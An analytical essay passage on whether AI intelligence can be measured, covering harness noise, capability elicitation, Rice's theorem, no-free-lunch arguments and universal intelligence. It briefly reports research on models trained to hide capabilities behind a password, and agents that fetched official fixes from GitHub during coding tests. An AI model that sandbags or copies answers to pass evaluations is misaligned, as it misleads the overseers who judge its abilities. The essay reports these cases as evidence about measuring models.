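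Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, suspected that some reported gaps between harnesses were noise, since most studies run each combination of model and harness only once. They ran seven models through three widely used coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model: one harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. The 8-to-9-point deficit coincided with answers that hit a length limit and that the harness did not let the model continue.

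Across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that changing the model moves scores over a range 5.2 times as wide as changing the harness does. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the reliability of model rankings across harnesses at 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, though the lower estimate is very uncertain. I think competent harnesses usually give similar results, and the big gaps appear when a harness leaves out something the model needs, such as its memory. Testers may not know that anything is missing until someone tries another harness.

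Further training can reveal even more. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's numbers to improve it at a task. Adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen numbers recovered up to half of the improvement, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each number takes 16 bits, a hundred of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. It seems unlikely that a skill like reading comprehension could be taught in so little space, so most of the skill was probably in the model already.

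*Bits That Count* (2026) gives a way to tell whether training has drawn out an existing capability or taught a new one. If a model already has the capability, a single example can sometimes bring out a large part of its best performance, while teaching a new capability takes orders of magnitude more information. In principle, we can use this difference to check whether a tool was already in an agent's set, but only for one task at a time, and someone has to think of the task first.

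A model's capability can also be completely hidden. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show certain capabilities only when given a password, then tested how well various techniques uncover those capabilities. They also note that people have often drawn new capabilities out of ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

This argument has the best evidence of the four. It shows that failing a test never proves an agent lacks the tool. More tests under better conditions can add to the list, but no number of tests can show that it is complete.

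### Rice's theorem

Examining an agent's program can't, in general, replace testing the agent. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem concerns what a program computes, so it doesn't apply to facts about the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if".

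Take the property of multiplying two numbers correctly, and suppose someone had a checker that could decide it for every program. Choose any program P and any input x, and write a new program Q that does the following:

1. Run P on x and ignore the result.
2. Multiply the two numbers that Q received.

Q multiplies correctly if P eventually stops on x, and otherwise never reaches its second step. We could therefore use the checker on Q to find out whether P stops on x. But Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

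It follows from Rice's theorem that no single procedure can correctly list what every program can do. We can still understand particular programs. For example, engineers can prove that a calculator's circuit multiplies correctly.

The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, which real agents don't have. Suppose a language model accepts at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. It has 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible inputs of full length. Since this number is finite, a tester with unlimited time could try them all. No real tester could, but the obstacle is the number of inputs rather than Rice's theorem. So I think the theorem is the least relevant of the four arguments to actual people and machines.

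### How "The Relativity of AGI" uses the theorem

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means an AI with broad ability. The paper appeared in January 2026. It defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. An agent has to meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from one task to another, and robustness. The breadth condition is

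P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is a task drawn at random according to the weighting, and Π is the score of agent A on that task with budget B. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the agent must score at least 0.8 on at least 95% of tasks by weight.

Majumdar then argues that whether an agent meets the conditions depends only on its behaviour, and that some agents meet them and others don't. He concludes from Rice's theorem that no computable procedure can correctly decide for every agent whether it is an AGI, and in particular that no agent can reliably certify itself or an improved successor as one.

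The proof has a gap, because Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. Program Q first runs P for as long as P takes, which an agent with a budget of a million steps can't do. An appendix to the paper treats an agent that exceeds its budget like a program that never stops, but a tester can stop the agent after a million steps and record a failure. With 1,000 tasks and an agent that makes no random choices, the tester needs to simulate at most a billion of its steps. As long as the tasks can be simulated and scored in finite time, this settles whether the agent meets the breadth condition.

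A different proof might still support the conclusion, because some questions remain undecidable even when agents are limited to programs that always stop. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) studies functions that can be computed using loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Rice's theorem is false for this class, yet no procedure can decide whether such a function ever gives the value zero. Let f(t) be 0 if program P stops on input x at exactly step t, and 1 otherwise. We can compute f(t) by running P for t steps, which always finishes, but f has a zero exactly when P stops on x.

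In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) works out exactly which properties are decidable for such classes of programs. The decidable properties include every property that depends on a fixed, finite set of inputs, because we can run the program on those inputs. Majumdar could therefore obtain an undecidable question by allowing infinitely many tasks, letting the budget grow with task length, and requiring success on every task.

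But his breadth condition requires less than that. Even with infinitely many tasks, a tester who can calculate their weights can run enough of them to cover 99.9% of the total weight. This gives the agent's success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, so only agents that close to the threshold remain undecided. I don't think this is a serious obstacle to certifying breadth, compared with the work of running the tests.

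Two of the paper's other results are also overstated. The first is that an arbitrarily small change in the weighting can make an agent fail the breadth condition, but the proof uses a change larger than δ, the failure rate that the condition allows. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks when the limit is 5% will still meet the condition after any shift of less than 4% of the weight. The second is that robustness fails whenever a disturbance harms performance on any share of tasks, however small. Its proof assumes that 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is false whenever δ is above zero.

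Majumdar's best-known claim is probably that statements about AGI are "not false but undefined" unless someone specifies the tasks and the rest. The claim rests on the observation that an agent may qualify as an AGI if all the weight is on a task it does well, but not if all the weight is on a task it does badly. This is simpler than Rice's theorem, which the claim doesn't depend on. Calling an agent an AGI without giving a weighting is like saying that a town is 300 miles away without saying from where. Once we supply what is missing, the statement is true or false, even if no one can find out which.

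### Unknowable is different from undefined

A proof that a question is undecidable assumes that the question has an answer. A program either stops or doesn't, and Turing proved that no procedure can always determine which. So if Rice's theorem did apply to an agent's abilities, there would have to be definite facts about those abilities.

Many sets in mathematics are well defined even though nobody can list them in full. The theorems of arithmetic, for example, are the statements that follow from a fixed set of axioms. There are infinitely many, so nobody will ever finish listing them, but a machine could print them one after another so that each eventually appears.

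As Matos mentions, no machine can list programs for exactly those functions that a program can compute for every input. Suppose a machine could print programs for all these functions, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and for nothing else. Define g(n) as fₙ(n) + 1. We can compute g for every n by running the nth program on n and adding one, so g should be on the list. But g differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list. Therefore no machine can print such a list, even though it's clear which functions would belong on it.

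It may be impossible to list all of an agent's tools. That would limit how well we can measure intelligence, since every test result would be a lower bound on what the agent can do. A result is a lower bound only if the agent's success is genuine. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early trials, the agents fetched the official repair from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs, which would have made the models look better at programming than they were. Luck can also inflate a score, so a careful tester repeats the test.

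Lower bounds are less useful for comparing agents. If one model scores 63% and another 70%, the first may still be capable of more, as Astra's two scores illustrate. One model may be more capable than the other even if we can't tell which.

The step from "nobody can list the tools" to "intelligence is an empty concept" requires another premise. One candidate is that a word has meaning only if we have a procedure for deciding when it applies. This premise is too strong, because it would also make "this program stops on every input" meaningless.

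A better argument is that the set of tools is undefined, not merely unknown. If something counts as a tool only relative to a task, and nothing determines which tasks to consider, then there is no fact about what belongs in the set. But then the conclusion follows from the missing choice of tasks, not from our inability to finish the list.

The same is true of comparisons. Even if we knew everything about agents A and B from the earlier table, we couldn't rank them without a weighting of tasks. But an agent with all of another's tools and more would rank higher even if nobody could list the tools of either. The argument for emptiness therefore needs the premise that nothing about the agents or the world makes one weighting of tasks more correct than another.

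## Why all problem-solvers tie when every possible problem counts equally

Counting every possible problem equally gives every agent the same score. This may seem the fairest weighting if none is more correct than another, because it neither names nor favours any task. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that scores tie for a broad class of methods, and several writers have since used the result to argue that general intelligence is impossible.

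### The theorem

The theorem is about searching. A searcher has a finite set of points to look at, such as possible designs for a bridge, and each point has one of finitely many values, such as what the design would cost. A problem is a function *f* that gives every point its value. The searcher starts out knowing nothing about *f*. It looks at a point, learns the value there, and uses all the values seen so far to choose the next point, until it has looked at *m* different points. Call the resulting list of values *d*. Then for any two methods of searching, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and for any *m* and *d*,

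Σ_f P(d | f, m, s₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, s₂),

where P(d | f, m, s) is the probability that method *s* sees exactly the list *d* on problem *f*, and the sum runs over every possible function.

So across all problems, the two methods produce any given list of values equally often. Any score that depends only on these values, such as the lowest one found, must have the same average for both. Wolpert and Macready point out that someone looking for the highest point does no better on average by going uphill than by going downhill, and that neither method beats picking points at random.

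The theorem leaves out some differences that matter in practice. It counts only the first time a searcher checks each point, so it doesn't show that a forgetful searcher who keeps checking the same place ties with one who remembers. It also ignores how long a searcher takes to choose each point, so a person who needs a second ties with one who needs a year, though most of us would call the quicker one more intelligent.

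Methods with equal averages can also have very different patterns of wins and losses. Suppose one method does worse than another by one point on 90 problems and better by nine points on the remaining ten. Their averages are the same, but someone who mainly wants to avoid large losses would prefer the first method, which never loses by more than one point. Wolpert and Macready show that methods can differ in roughly this way, though they had only a preliminary understanding of when this happens.

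### Eight problems on three points

The smallest interesting case has three points, a, b and c, each with the value 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. Suppose the goal is to find a point with the value 1 by checking only two points.

| Values at a, b, c | Looking at b and c | Looking at a and b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | fails | fails |
| 001 | succeeds | fails |
| 011 | succeeds | succeeds |
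| 111 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 010 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 100 | fails | succeeds |
| 101 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 110 | succeeds | succeeds |

Both searches succeed on six of the eight functions, and so does every other search. Four functions have a 1 at whichever point the searcher checks first, and two of the other four have a 1 at whichever point it checks next. Counting all functions equally amounts to tossing a fair coin for each value, so a 0 at one point is no evidence about the others, and a cleverer rule for choosing the second point can't help. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the same observation about programs that learn from labelled examples. Under equal weights, the labels a program has seen don't change the probabilities of the unseen ones, so no agent can learn anything useful from experience in such a world.

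Now let a, b and c be three dates in spring, each with the value 1 if the ice on a lake has melted by then and 0 if it hasn't. Melted ice stays melted, so the values never fall from a to c, and only the first four functions in the table can occur. The methods no longer tie, because checking b and c finds a 1 in 3 of these 4 cases, while checking a and b finds one in only 2. The other four functions would restore the tie, since checking b and c succeeds on 3 of them and checking a and b succeeds on all 4, but they never occur on this lake.

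The tie can survive when some problems are excluded. If exactly one of the three points has a 1, only 001, 010 and 100 remain, and any two looks succeed in 2 cases out of 3. The tie can also survive unequal weights. If each point independently has a 10% chance of being a 1, any two looks succeed 19% of the time. Wolpert and Macready mention both kinds of case, and English's *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* extends the result to infinitely many weightings. The tie holds as long as shuffling the values among the points leaves the weights unchanged. The lake example doesn't meet this condition, because 001 can occur and 100 cannot.

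Wolpert and Macready also warn that knowing only that problems have *some* structure gives no reason to prefer one method over another, because the methods tie again when we average over all possible weightings. But even a loose description of the structure can be enough to break the tie. Suppose we know that the values either never fall or never rise from a to c, but not which. Six functions remain. Looking at both ends succeeds on five of them, while looking at the middle and one end succeeds on four.

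### The argument against general intelligence

The blog post *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017) quotes an essay in which the AI researcher François Chollet applies the theorem to intelligence. He wrote that no algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems, so if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, "it can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". This overlooks groups of problems that include more than one problem but not every possible one. For example, we can say that looking at c first is a good method on every lake where ice stays melted, without naming a particular lake.

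Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) use the theorem against definitions of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. If a definition covers everything computable, they say, no system can meet it, because no single algorithm is best for every problem. If it covers only what humans can do, or only work that people pay for, they think it's inconsistent to call the ability general. This second objection is mostly about the word "general", since people call a shop a general store even though it doesn't sell everything.

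They also restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so it will lose to a system that concentrates on a few. But Wolpert and Macready's theorem does not involve energy, and the restated argument depends on the assumption that effort put into one task does not help with others. Addition is a counterexample, because a child can learn it with finite effort and then solve infinitely many sums.

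Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain that have utility. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They require utility to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, but leave its definition to others because they consider that choice largely separate from their argument.

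The theorem also applies to speed of adaptation, because the number of looks a searcher needs before finding a 1 is a score that depends only on the values seen. When every problem counts equally, no searcher adapts faster than another on average. One system can be more adaptable overall only after someone has decided which tasks count, and the definition does this for tasks outside the human domain only through the word "utility". Suppose one system learns to design proteins in a day and to forecast floods in a month, and another does the reverse. To decide which is more adaptable, we have to know how useful each skill is.

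LeCun has also described intelligence without mentioning utility. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he holds that real intelligence appears when an agent solves new problems without prior training. He cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." But an agent can only guess at a problem that has nothing in common with anything it has met or that evolution or its designers prepared it for. If it does better than chance over many new problems, they must share something with the old ones.

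### How small a share of problems a brain can solve

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that humans are specialized because there are so many possible functions that we can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of them. A calculation about vision supports that estimate.

Suppose a picture reaches the brain as a million signals, each either on or off. There are 2^1,000,000 such pictures, a number with 301,030 digits. A recognition problem is a rule that assigns yes or no to every picture, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) problems. Suppose also that 10^15 bits are enough to describe everything about a brain that affects its answers. Then there are at most 2^(10^15) brains that answer differently from one another, and together they solve at most that many problems. This is a negligible share of all the problems, and it would be negligible even with 51 signals instead of a million, because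 2^51 is more than twice 10^15.

The calculation is right, but a similar one applies to anything finite. A computer with a billion times as much memory would solve a negligible share of the problems with 80 signals, so the result can't show that humans are more specialized than other agents. Stuart Armstrong, who studies risks from AI, writes in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that humans would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program will do. Wei Dai replied in the comments that nothing with limited computing power could predict it.

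Nearly all the problems that brains miss also have little or no pattern. A problem has a pattern if we can describe it in less space than a full list of its answers takes. Few lists can be shortened this way, because there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. At most a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of all strings of *n* bits have a description at least *k* bits shorter than the string. For *k* = 20, that is fewer than two in a million. Nearly all the recognition problems above therefore have no description much shorter than a separate answer for every picture. There are far more pictures than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could set such a problem or mark the answers. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) says the same of the theorem's weighting, which gives the vast majority of the weight to functions that are nearly random.

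LeCun has another argument that doesn't depend on counting functions. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he says we think we're general because we can only imagine problems we can understand. There may well be orderly problems that no human has thought of. But his examples of human weakness are route planning, chess and solving equations, which people understand well enough to have written the programs that beat them.

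### Hassabis's reply

In a dispute in December 2025, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues take general intelligence to mean the ability to learn any computable task, and universal intelligence to mean the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. They argue that humans have neither, because even if a brain could in theory compute anything, its finite memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

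That is a fair reply to Hassabis's theoretical argument, but he also gave a more practical one. According to The Decoder, he was amazed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Like the earlier comparison with falcons and whales, this suggests that very different real-world problems have a lot in common, and that brains can exploit this.

LeCun's favourite evidence is chess. He said "we suck" at it because we don't have the memory to follow enough lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. They are right that humans are far from the best possible chess players, but an agent's skill at one game is different from the range of things it can learn. Carlsen could learn to drive a car or cook a meal, which a chess program can't do.

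LeCun compares what humans can do with all possible functions, and Hassabis compares it with what a hunter-gatherer needed. Humans look narrow in the first comparison and broad in the second, and both descriptions are accurate. Hassabis's comparison is more useful for deciding whether one real agent is more intelligent than another, because every real agent looks equally narrow in LeCun's.

### Hoel's superorganism

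The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *superintelligence is a free lunch*, first published in 2017, recognizes that the theorem counts possibilities without weighting them by likelihood. He therefore relies on a broader "No Free Lunch principle", the idea that improving an organism or a machine for some purposes makes it worse for others. He imagines an organism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature living there now. It would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build this superorganism, even though we can define it. He thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason, since no single brain or network will play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers quickly and make up a funny story.

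A superintelligence doesn't have to beat every specialist at its own specialty, as the superorganism does. Hoel defines superintelligence as something compared to which humans would seem like children, and an adult can lose to a child at hide-and-seek. His principle also needs its own evidence, since he isn't relying on the mathematics. In 2017 he cited a network trained for one task that did badly at another, and a study in which no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. In a later note he conceded that single agents now do very well at many tasks and said he expects human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime, but he still considers true superintelligence impossible.

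A reader commenting on the essay objects that trade-offs are unavoidable only at the limit of what's possible, and that humans may be far from that limit. Suppose that no system's scores on two skills can add up to more than 100. A system with 50 on each can improve at one skill only by getting worse at the other, but a person with 20 on each can improve at both. The reader adds that machines can be very fast by human standards even though the speed of light limits them all.

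*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Hoel and to the writer Kevin Kelly, who denies that intelligence has a single dimension. The essay grants that nothing can be best at everything, but counts only the problems that matter for predicting and changing the actual world. Human brains must also keep a body alive, win allies within a group, run on little energy and fit through a birth canal. A machine's designers could give up abilities it doesn't need, such as some of our social instincts, in exchange for better reasoning, so trade-offs might even help the machine overtake us.

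This is a good answer to the claim that trade-offs will keep machines near the human level, but a weaker answer to how we should compare agents. The essay describes the relevant problems as those that matter for manipulating the world, "whatever those might be", but a surgeon and a general need different skills to do that.

### Must a generalist lose to specialists?

Armstrong considers the no-free-lunch theorems "uninteresting" as they stand, because an intelligence needs to perform well only in almost all or most environments, not in all of them. But "most" depends on how we count. If every function in the three-point example counts equally, every search succeeds on the same share of them, 6 out of 8. Armstrong therefore needs an agent that does well in most of the environments it is likely to meet.

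He then supposes that a more relevant restriction holds, under which a generalist is always pitifully bad compared with a specialist. He imagines agents with three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. An agent's power is the product of its three scores, so a very low score in any of them greatly reduces it. Agents with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. If all three take equal effort to build, the most specialized agent is the best one to build, even though the product for a given total is highest when the scores are equal.

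The conclusion depends on the numbers Armstrong chose. If the same effort raised the specialist's best score only to 70, its power would be 1,750, less than that of the (20, 20, 5) agent. The conclusion also depends on whether specialists can work together. Armstrong assumes they can't, so combining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than the 2,500 either has alone. If the combination kept the best of both, it would have (100, 100, 5) and a power of 50,000. Armstrong offers the model only as an example of how general intelligence could fail to be an advantage, and he remains convinced that general intelligence is possible.

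Dai objected that humans learned to specialize in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced a species specialized in any of them. This would be hard to explain if building a generalist and letting it specialize were a bad method. Armstrong answered that even minimal understanding and planning can achieve a lot. With this answer he explains the human success, but he also concedes that a modest general ability can be very useful.

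Specialists do win on some tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins, and conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. LeCun and Manyika (2026) also describe the protein models that work well as very specialized, though they mention a hope for more generic ones. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure and can harm it when they compete for the same capacity. They add that a broad system might match the protein specialist if it developed specialized parts. So whether a generalist has to lose depends on how much the tasks have in common and how well its parts work together, neither of which can be determined from the theorem.

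### An assumption about the world

We can't avoid assuming something about which problems occur. Even an agent's past success doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because Wolpert and Macready show that logic alone can't establish how well a method will do on the rest of a problem from how well it has done so far. The philosopher David Hume similarly argued in the eighteenth century that experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past, though everyone who builds a bridge assumes that it will.

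*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that it is absurd to assume, in real situations, that any observation is equally possible at any point. If that were true, general learning would be futile, which contradicts our experience. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proposes giving more weight to problems with more structure, without favouring any one class of structured problems over another. This is the kind of specific assumption that Wolpert and Macready require, and it doesn't refer to any particular task.

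An assumption about the world can rank agents for several tasks at once. On the lake, a rower wants a date when the ice has melted (a 1), and a skater wants a date when it hasn't (a 0). Each can check two of the three dates, and the four possible functions count equally.

| Dates checked | Finds open water | Finds ice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a and c | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| b and c | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
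| a and b | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Checking a and c dominates both of the other methods, so it ranks above them however much we care about rowing or skating. We only need to know how ice behaves to see this. But to say whether checking b and c is better than checking a and b, we also have to decide whether the rower or the skater matters more.

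## Averaging over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter avoid the tie by weighting problems unequally. Their measure, universal intelligence, is the sum of the rewards an agent can expect in every environment a computer could simulate, with simple environments weighted more than complicated ones. When a critic cited the no-free-lunch theorem against them, they replied that they had not given all environments the same weight.

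### An agent, an environment and a reward

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.

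In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing two heads wins 64% of rounds and guessing one wins only 32%, so an agent that notices the bias will change its guess. The agent learns the goal from the rewards, so nobody has to explain it.

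They think almost any game, problem or test can be described this way. Ng (2025) is less sure in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, because a program that generates pictures often has no clear environment, goal or reward. We could appoint a judge to score the pictures, but choosing a judge also means choosing a task.

Next, we need one number for how well an agent does in an environment. Suppose one agent soon earns 0.9 points per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at around round 640 and then stays ahead, so which agent did better depends on how much we care about early rewards.

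A common solution is to shrink each reward according to how far in the future it comes. Legg and Hutter reject this because any fixed rate of shrinking would make the agent too short-sighted for some tasks. They instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and define the agent's score in an environment as

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where r₁ is the reward in round 1, and so on, and E means the expected value. Some of these environments pay early and others pay late. The choice between quick success and patience therefore hasn't disappeared, since it now depends on how much weight each environment gets.

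### Why simpler environments weigh more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test may ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, then 58 for k = 5. People answer 10 because the rule "add two" is simpler.

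A good guess can still turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or No?" For the first twelve notes, anyone who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player will then say yes to the thirteenth, but this time the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who never saw the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards sensible guessing on average.

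They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something:

K(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = x,

where U is the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language in which we write the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves.

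Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded total reward.

The weights depend on how simple an environment is to describe, which is different from how easy it is to do well in. For example, a very complicated world might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every agent would succeed there, but the world would have little weight because describing it takes a long program. The weights are meant to favour agents that look for simple explanations, rather than agents that solve hard problems.

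IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue is useless at anything else. A basic program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. A program that remembers two rounds instead of one should score higher still, and so should one that also plans two rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses.

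### AIXI

Hutter had earlier described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI uses each environment's weight as the initial probability that it is in that environment. As observations arrive, it raises the probability of environments in which they were likely and lowers that of the others. Before each action, it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

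*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has the highest possible universal intelligence exactly when it acts as well as possible given those starting probabilities. So AIXI is the most intelligent agent if the probabilities are a reasonable guess about the world.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Intelligence tests reward simple answers, but this is weak support for the razor because the people who write the tests chose those answers. A better defence is that an agent has to start with some assumption, and that scientists have often done well by trying simple theories first. But even if simplicity is a good guide, people may disagree about which environments are simple.

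### A different programming language can reverse the order

Suppose one agent earns the full reward of 1 in a maze, another earns 1 in a card game, and each earns nothing in every other environment. In some programming language, the shortest program for the maze has 2 bits and the shortest for the card game has 5. The maze agent scores 2^(−2) = 0.25, and the card player scores 2^(−5), or about 0.031. In another language, with a short command for card games and a longer one for mazes, the two lengths could be swapped. The card player would then lead by 0.25 to 0.031, although both agents behave as before.

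Real programming languages also differ in what they make easy to describe. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a reference machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly using lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and U′, there is a constant *c* such that

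|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every x.

A universal machine is one that can imitate every other machine. If a program of *q* bits makes U′ imitate U, then U′ can run anything written for U by adding those *q* bits to the program. The same is true in reverse, and neither added length depends on x. Many mathematicians therefore pick a machine arbitrarily, as *Law without law* (2017) does. Legg and Hutter call K "nearly independent" of the machine and think the added length is small for reasonable machines.

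But the theorem limits how much an environment's *length* can change, and a few bits of length can change its *weight* a lot. In the example, each length changed by only 3 bits, yet the maze went from eight times the card game's weight to an eighth of it. If the imitating program is 100 bytes (800 bits) long, the theorem allows a weight to change by a factor of 2^800, a number with 241 digits.

A constant of 800 bits matters a great deal for universal intelligence, though it hardly matters when we measure the complexity of a long film. This is because the weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments hold nearly all the weight. These have the shortest programs, for which a few hundred bits can make the most difference.

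Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If we record the results of a million coin tosses, the chance that a random program on an ordinary machine prints that exact string is about 2^(−1,000,000). We can then build a second machine that prints the string when its program is "0" and, when a program begins with "1", runs the rest of it as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, but a random program makes it print the string at least half the time.

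Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, though they describe the measure as objective in the same list of properties.

### Leike and Hutter's proofs

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how serious the problem is. It begins with a case where the choice of machine does little harm. If a program only has to predict the next digit of a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. The program sees every digit whatever it predicts, so the evidence eventually corrects bad initial assumptions.

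An agent that chooses its own actions may never see the evidence it needs. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy (a way of behaving) and construct an environment that seems normal as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is 0 forever, which they call hell. They then choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program. An AIXI built on that machine starts out assigning a high probability that departing from the policy leads to hell, and while it follows the policy, it never sees evidence to the contrary. It departs only when it expects almost no reward from following the policy.

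Suppose the task is to predict binary digits and the policy gets only every third digit right. AIXI follows the policy, so it is right a third of the time, while guessing by coin toss would be right half the time.

They prove several things about universal intelligence itself:

- An AIXI built for one machine can score as close as we like to the minimum when another machine sets the weights.
- For any computable policy, some machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum. This includes the policy of doing nothing.
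- If only a fixed number of rounds count, there is a machine on which all agents tie.

A single environment is enough to rig the weights against AIXI. In it, an agent that takes the same first action as AIXI never receives any reward, and an agent that takes any other first action receives the maximum. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight and all the others share the remaining 0.1%, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

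To produce the tie, they use a machine whose programs all begin with a list of random bits, one for each round that counts. If an agent has two possible actions, the machine reverses the agent's choice whenever that round's bit is 1. Every list has the same weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, whatever the agent does. As in the three-point example, the tie comes from a symmetry in the weights.

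*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) summarizes these results by claiming that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. This is exactly true when only a fixed number of rounds count. When the rounds go on forever, Leike and Hutter prove only that the choice of machine can bring the agent as close to optimal as we like.

Their most important result here is a proof that no agent dominates another when we consider every computable environment. Suppose two agents, A and B, act differently after the same history. We can build an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what A does and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B in this environment, but the order reverses if we reward B's action instead. Some machine has a short program for the first environment and long programs for all others, so A scores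 higher when we use that machine. Another machine favors B in the same way. So if two agents ever behave differently in a way that affects their rewards, which one is more intelligent depends on the choice of machine.

This includes AIXI and a program that always presses the same button. Some comparisons may still be less doubtful than others in practice, because the environments in the proof are very strange. For example, few people would change their opinion of a chess player on learning that good chess earns a low reward in some possible environment.

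### The search for a natural machine

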